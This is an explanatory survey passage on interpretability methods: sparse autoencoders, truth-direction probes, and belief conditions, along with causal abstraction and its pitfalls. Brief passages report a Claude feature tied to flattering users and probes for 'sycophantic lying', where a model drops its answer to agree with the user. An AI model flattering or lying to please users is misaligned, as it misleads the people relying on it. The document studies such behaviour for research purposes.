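A researcher can look for these three directions without knowing the concepts in advance by training a sparse autoencoder. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes it as a two-layer network that takes a state as input and learns to reproduce it. Its middle layer is much larger than the state, but training keeps most of its units at zero for any given input, so each unit must stand for a pattern that recurs on its own. In the example, the autoencoder could describe the state (1, 0) with one active unit for "bird". Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original network, but someone still has to work out what it represents.

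The best-known application is a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, but only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the network, it kept mentioning the bridge.

Chalmers also reports several weaknesses. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Only about half of London's 32 boroughs had units of their own. Other bridges could also activate the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit for "sycophancy" was active when the network flattered the user. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so that unit may mark a type of behaviour rather than an atom the network reasons with.

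As with formulas for single neurons, an interpretable unit is not in itself evidence of learning, so its label needs a control. Hornischer and Leitgeb cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can identify interpretable units even in transformers with random weights. Amplifying a unit is a better test because it shows whether the unit's direction affects the output. Even so, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions from the strong claim that all do, and reports counterexamples to the strong claim in some networks.

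A list of active units is a list of atoms with no connectives. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

### How truth directions handle "not"

Researchers have studied "not" most closely through truth directions. They give a language model true and false sentences, record its internal state at the last token of each, and fit a direction, called a probe, along which the states for true sentences score higher than those for false ones. The text supplies the formula, so the researchers don't need to know which neurons represent, for example, Paris. If the direction represents truth, it should also classify new sentences with "not", "and" and "or".

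The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier that could separate true statements from false ones using a network's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested that this happens because true statements without "not" tend to link words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", while true statements with "not" tend to link words that occur together less often, such as "Paris" and "Japan".

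| Statement | Truth | Association | Truth + association | Truth + 2 × association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both probes in the last two columns classify the plain statements perfectly. On the negated statements, the first can't separate true from false, and the second labels every true statement false and every false one true. Isolating truth therefore requires data that include negated statements.

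Marks and Tegmark found all three relationships in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in middle layers and lined up in later ones. Larger networks also represented truth more uniformly. By shifting activations along the truth directions, the researchers could make a network treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

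Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this explanation into an equation:

state ≈ topic average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τp has the same values as the association column. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points towards true statements when they are plain and towards false ones when they are negated. In one layer of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether they were plain or negated. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

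In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and found that the result depends on the network.

| Network | Topics with successful transfer to "not" |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

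"Successful" means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, so some successes could be barely better than chance. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and probed it for the truth of plain statements. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the truth direction comes from training the network rather than from fitting the probe.

It also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results from probing every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe fitted to plain statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. The network's state in these layers resembles its state for the same sentence without "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had studied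 layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P explain about equal shares of the variation due to truth. Poulis and colleagues consider this a stage in the network's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

### "And", "or" and counting

Bürger and colleagues report that t_G also works for sentences with "and" and "or", though they fitted it without such sentences. Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to simple statements transferred to both connectives in Llama-3.1-8B, but worked better for "and" than for "or" on three of the six topics.

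AUROC is a weak test of these connectives because a network could do well without distinguishing them. For example, it could score each sentence by adding 1 for every true part and subtracting 1 for every false part.

| True parts | Score | "φ and ψ" | "φ or ψ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | true | true |
| one | 0 | false | true |
| neither | −2 | false | false |

True "and" sentences always score higher than false "and" sentences, and the same holds for "or" sentences, so the AUROC is 1 for both types. But the score doesn't depend on which connective the sentence contains. A sentence with one true part scores 0 whether it is a false conjunction or a true disjunction, so the failure would appear only if a single cut-off were used for both types. Comparing these false conjunctions directly with these true disjunctions would better test whether the denotations reflect the meanings of the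 connectives.

Transfer breaks down when the network has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues tested this with equations of one to three operations and with sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. The figures below come from layer 25.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| equations with one operation | city statements: plain, with "not", with "and" | 0.96 on average |
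| counting over two cities | counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| counting over five cities | the same kind of sentence | 0.82 |
| equations with two operations | equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

The network carries some information about whether a count over five cities is correct, since a probe fitted to such sentences reaches 0.82. But the direction differs from the one for simpler counts. Asking the network whether a statement is correct also changes the directions considerably. The experiments cover networks with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the same holds in larger ones.

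### One truth direction or several?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger network, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others but failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which the network abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted to all the data sets together worked on all of them, including sycophantic lying.

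So a general direction exists, even though a probe fitted to one kind of statement may not find it. Ying and colleagues concluded that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They then tested whether the network uses these directions by shifting its activations along them. Shifts along specialised directions made the network more confident in correct answers, but shifts along the general direction slightly reduced its performance. The direction that best fits the single notion of truth used in logic may therefore contribute little to the network's answers.

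Schouten and colleagues note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that a successful probe might respond to a property that only correlates with truth in the training data, such as whether a belief is widely held. Distinguishing truth from popular belief requires false statements that most people believe.

### When does a state count as a belief?

A truth direction shows at most that a network treats a sentence as true. Chalmers argues that to understand an AI system, we also need to know its attitudes to propositions. Believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal, even though the proposition is the same. He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is what he calls "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of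 winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Such a log can't be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

Philosophers have proposed two main conditions for a state to represent a proposition:

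- **Information:** the state correlates with the proposition's being true, under suitable conditions.
- **Use:** the state affects later processing and behaviour in ways appropriate to the proposition.

Chalmers notes that neither seems to be enough alone, and that more and more theories combine them. Jacqueline Harding adds a third condition, that the state can misrepresent. A state for "there is a bird" must be able to occur when there is no bird, and its occurrence must then count as a mistake.

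Experiments on Othello, a board game, meet the first two conditions fairly well. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and found that probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to represent a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

Causal tracing, which finds the activations that matter most for an answer, relies almost entirely on use. Meng and colleagues located activations that led a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and edited the network so that it output Rome instead. The edited network also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called …" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed the network's responses to mentions of the tower but not to mentions of Rome, whereas a change in the belief itself should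 have changed both.

Probes and causal tracing both require the researcher to choose the proposition in advance. Feng and colleagues loosened this requirement by first using probes to detect names and countries, then using another probe to determine which belong together. Given a text about several people, their method can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every combination. It still covers only the kinds of names and relations for which they trained probes.

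Some philosophers object that networks have no minds and so can't believe anything. Chalmers replies that one can use a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This avoids the dispute about minds, but it greatly weakens the claim that a network has an attitude.

Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that people are often wrong too, and that a network that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, he suggests treating it like a person who neither quite believes nor quite disbelieves something.

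A third difficulty is that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, according to many philosophers. If the liquid in our seas and taps had a different chemical composition but looked and behaved the same, an identical network might represent that liquid instead of water. The network's activations alone would then not determine which proposition it believes. Chalmers proposes either including facts about the environment in the interpretation or using descriptions that depend less on it, such as "the clear liquid around here".

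## Testing whether an assignment of formulas explains behaviour

Any network can satisfy any consistent set of formulas if we have enough freedom to choose what its states stand for. Philosophers call this kind of argument a triviality objection, because a claim that holds for every network gives no information about any particular one. An assignment therefore needs to pass a further test before it can count as an explanation.

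### The triviality objection

The objection follows from Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition of a semantic encoding. Suppose a network always settles in the same state, and let L be any consistent knowledge base. If we choose an encoding function that maps this state to the set of all models of L, the network is a semantic encoding of L. We can choose a different function to make the same network encode any other consistent knowledge base. If each state may represent only one interpretation, the network needs at least as many limit states as L has models, but any network with enough limit states can still encode L.

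Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, attribute the best-known versions of the argument to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), and mention an earlier one by Ian Hinckfuss. The argument was directed against the theory that the mind is a computer program running on the brain. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor, because some mapping takes the wall's physical states to the program's states. If so, running a program doesn't distinguish a brain from a wall. d'Avila Garcez and Odense restrict the encoding function because of their version of the argument, which they call the Wordstar problem.

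Changing what a single neuron stands for can make a network encode the negation of the original formula. For example, the two-neuron network that alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) encodes A ↔ B if the neurons stand for A and B and "on" means true. If the second neuron instead stands for "not B", then B is true when that neuron is off. The state (0, 0) then makes A false and B true, and (1, 1) makes A true and B false, so the network encodes "A or B but not both", which is the negation of A ↔ B.

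### Which restrictions block the second reading?

One proposal is to allow only simple maps, in which each neuron determines the truth value of one atom. Up to logical equivalence, there are 15 consistent formulas about two atoms, and the network can encode any of them if the map is unrestricted. With simple maps, it can encode only two, A ↔ B and its negation. Requiring simplicity doesn't settle which of the two it encodes, because reading a neuron as "not B" is as simple as reading it as "B".

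Requiring continuity, so that similar states represent similar interpretations, doesn't help either. With graded activations, B could be true to degree x or to degree 1 − x, where x is the second neuron's activation, and both assignments are continuous. With on/off neurons, every function of the state is continuous because the states are separate points.

One might also require the formula to match the network's causal structure. If an experimenter holds the second neuron off, the first still receives an input of at least 2 − 1 = 1 and stays on. On the original reading, A is then true and B is false, which violates A ↔ B. On the other reading, both atoms are true, which violates "A or B but not both". Both formulas therefore fail this requirement. The neurons agree in the undisturbed network because they go through the same cycle in step, not because one copies the other.

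Data can distinguish the two readings only if the network has inputs. If B means "the hall light is on" and a light sensor switches on the second neuron, the neuron stands for B, not its negation. The network in the example has no inputs, so only a convention that "on" means true can exclude the second reading.

| Restriction | Blocks the reading "not B"? |
|---|---|
| One atom per neuron | No |
| Continuity | No |
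| Causal structure | Yes, but it blocks "B" as well |
| Fit with data | Only if the network has inputs |
| "On" always means true | Yes, by convention |

d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare such restrictions with replies to Searle. Some philosophers require a computational state to carry information about the outside world, others require the physical parts to be related as the parts of the computation are, and others require the computation to benefit the organism. By analogy with the last of these, d'Avila Garcez and Odense are most interested in encodings that affect how well a network learns its data. They add that nobody has yet found general conditions for when an encoding function is relevant to a dataset.

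### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction requires an assignment of formulas to fit both the data and the network's causal structure. The formulas, together with an order for evaluating them, form an algorithm. An experimenter changes an intermediate step in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the two respond in the same way.

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists give to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as "same", as do two mismatched pairs. With four on/off inputs, one possible algorithm is:

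- Left ↔ (x₁ ↔ x₂): the left pair matches.
- Right ↔ (x₃ ↔ x₄): the right pair matches.
- Same ↔ (Left ↔ Right): both pairs match or neither does.

The network below is adapted from theirs. Two hidden neurons, u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), compare the left pair, and u₃ and u₄ compare the right pair in the same way. The sums l = u₁ + u₂ and r = u₃ + u₄ are the absolute differences within the pairs. Later neurons compute the output, max(0, |l − r| − 0.99(l + r)). An output of 0 means "same", and a positive output means "different".

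The hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ together carry the variable Left, which is true when they are equal. To test it, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Use the algorithm to predict the answer for the base when Left takes its value from the source.
3. Run the network on the source and record u₁ and u₂.
4. Run the network on the base, replace u₁ and u₂ with the recorded values, and let the later neurons compute the output.
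5. Compare the output with the prediction.

| Run | Input | Left | Right | u₁ to u₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | true | false | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01: different |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | false | true | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01: different |
| Base with Left from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | false | false | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0: same |

The network outputs "different" for each input alone, but "same" after the swap, as the algorithm predicts. Unlike Hornischer and Leitgeb's interventions on LeNet, a swap uses only values the network produces on another input.

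Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of predictions that are correct. The network gives the predicted answer for all 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source. If we assign Left to u₁ and u₃ instead, only 146 predictions (57%) are correct, barely more than the 128 that would be correct with no swap.

The general definition requires the same agreement for every permitted intervention i:

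τ(outcome of the network under i) = outcome of the algorithm under ω(i)

Here τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own block of neurons, as in the example. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even then, there may be more than one way to align the same network with the same algorithm.

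### Aligning a trained network

A trained network is unlikely to reserve two neurons for Left. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study led by Geiger trained a network on this task and found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. After rotating the activation space, the study did find directions that matched each variable.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from examples of swaps. It converts the base and source states into the new coordinates, copies some coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back to activations. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The conversion is called the alignment map, and its final score is computed on pairs not used in training.

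Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a three-layer network in which four numbers describe each object. The network solved the task with over 99% accuracy. With a rotation, they found the same pattern as the original study. They could swap both Left and Right successfully in the early layers, but the score dropped substantially in the third. One could conclude that the network compares the pairs early and has merged the results by the third layer.

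This conclusion depended on the type of map. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as turn it, the score was close to perfect in every layer. They also tested a different algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. It scored around 50%, chance level, with every type of map.

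### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few other assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different states in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it.

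A map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the network's state, computes the values of the algorithm's variables, and after a swap returns a state that makes the network give the required answer. The map, rather than the network, may therefore be carrying out the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit with two inner variables. D₁ records whether the left pair matches, while D₂ computes the answer to the whole task directly from the four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. Left can be defined as D₁, and Right as "D₁ and D₂ agree". Changing Left while keeping Right fixed then requires changing both D₁ and D₂, and the output changes with D₂. All 256 swaps of Left give the predicted answers, although the circuit never combines Left and Right. A linear map, such as a rotation, couldn't produce this result, because no weighted sum of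 D₁ and D₂ shows whether they agree.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task at all. On the comparison of pairs, the most complex map scored over 80% with an untrained network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

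| Pythia networks | Can they do the task? | Score with a complex map |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, untrained | No | 100% |
| 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than when untrained |
| 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Near perfect |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained networks. Their scores are still possible because a swap usually creates a state that neither input produced, and the map can place that state wherever the network happens to give the required answer.

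The 410M network began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained network, and its score roughly followed the network's own accuracy. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. A linear map misses any variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but if non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complex they may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

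### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that a map should work on cases unlike those used to train it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps usually worked on new test examples, but the score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm is supposed to work for any name. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed the problem even without a limit on complexity.

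Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. For them, a network implements an algorithm if some map gives the right results under every intervention, since such a map lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. They concede that this standard is easy to meet. Even the circuit with the idle D₁ implements the two-step algorithm. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation, and an explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

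They also suggest that the complex maps are hard to find in practice, since reversible networks failed to learn them. However, the networks failed on only one of the three algorithms tested, the one that copies the first object, and Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to a reversible network that was too small.

A third option is to keep the maps linear and accept that they may miss something. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that required a non-linear map, although there are examples in small recurrent networks.

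### How a linear map can mislead

Requiring the map to be linear does not completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but can't affect the output because it has no outgoing connections. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

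For example, suppose the first coordinate of a state is the gender neuron and the second is the direction that controls the verb. A positive second coordinate produces "are".

| State | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", with the diagonal component from "the woman" | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| "The woman", with the diagonal component from "the man" | 0 | −1.5 | is |

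The map swaps the component along the diagonal halfway between the gender and number coordinates. The states differ only in gender, but part of that difference lies along the diagonal, so the swap also shifts the number coordinate. The results of both swaps match the false rule that men take "is" and women take "are", although the network gives "is" for both in ordinary use.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs, an unrelated direction steers the output, and the map connects the two. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they found the false rule about gender in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates.

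The other example is more plausible than that rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations alone failed to find such a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. If the swap works correctly, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, changes the answer from 91 to 81.

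Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional part of the activation space that the map used.

| Part removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions (average of ten trials) | 99.12% |

The network could still add almost perfectly without this part of the space, so it apparently doesn't need it. However, networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and Llama may still represent the carry in a non-linear way. The direction separating carries from non-carries was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The two directions could be aligned for subject-verb number agreement, which is a genuine feature.

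A successful swap shows that a change along certain directions is enough to produce the predicted output. A separate test, such as removing those directions, is needed to show whether the network ordinarily uses them.

### Predicting cases nobody has tested

A formula that passes all these tests may still be useful only for describing the cases already examined. Geiger and colleagues illustrate how to predict new cases with the example of a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the two-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. If she can't, whatever carries Right in her mind represents at best sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

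They cite evidence that this works for language models too. Huang and colleagues (2025) located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether a network would answer variants of a task correctly. In one task, the network must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants change the currency, for instance to Turkish lira. Roughly, the network answered correctly when it applied its existing algorithm to the new input. The alignment map that failed on new names doesn't support such predictions.

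### Locating an error

A formula can also help find the source of a wrong answer. Suppose the weight from x₁ to u₁ in the comparison network drops from 1 to 0. The left pair (1, 0) now leaves both u₁ and u₂ at 0, so the network treats the pair as a match and answers "same" instead of "different" for the input (1, 0, 1, 1).

In terms of the algorithm, Left is wrong and the rest of the calculation is correct. If this diagnosis is right, swapping in Left from an input that begins with 0, 1 should correct the answer, and it does. The network should also fail on all four inputs that begin with 1, 0 and on no others, which is also what happens.

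Calling this an error assumes that the algorithm is the right standard. The damaged network perfectly matches another algorithm, in which Left means x₂ → x₁ instead of x₁ ↔ x₂, and Left is never wrong by that standard. Geiger and colleagues recognise that misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description. They suggest we might do so because the preferred algorithm is simpler, or because a larger system tends to correct deviations from it. In a trained network, the training labels could provide such a standard.

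### Supporting a guarantee

A high score does not guarantee that the formulas hold for every input. The undamaged comparison network has only 16 inputs, so one can check that it satisfies Same ↔ (Left ↔ Right) on all of them. A language model has too many inputs to check this way. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of swaps chosen in the same way would fail. This confidence does not extend to other kinds of input, such as sentences with new names, which require either further tests or a proof from the weights, like those discussed under verification.

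### Do the weights already explain everything?

A sceptic could object that the formula is unnecessary, because the weights and the input already determine every activation and output, as well as what would happen under any intervention. On this view, a formula only redescribes part of what the weights already explain.

The sceptic is right that the formula adds no further cause. If Left affects the output, it does so through u₁ and u₂ and their connections. The objection is also fair when a complicated map performs the computation, as with the circuit that never uses D₁. In that case, the formula describes the circuit and map together and is misleading about the circuit alone.

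But the weights contain many details that make no difference to the answers. Tripling all the weights in the first layer of the comparison network also triples its output, so an output of 0 remains 0 and every answer stays the same. In an explanation based on exact weights, these would be two different cases, whereas the formula describes what they have in common. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that even if we could record and manipulate every neuron in a brain, we might still not understand how the person thinks. They hold that a good explanation should describe a competence compactly enough to predict new behaviour. However, they doubt that anyone could ask for more than a causal account of a single behaviour of a single system at one time.

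Examining the weights can also reveal failures of the formula that tests on zeros and ones would miss. The comparison network gives the right answer for all on/off inputs, but it disagrees with the formula on the graded input (1, 0, 0.001, 0). Neither pair matches exactly, so the formula predicts "same". The differences are l = 1 and r = 0.001, which give an output of 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so the network's answer is "different". The factor 0.99 in the weights shows where to look for this failure.
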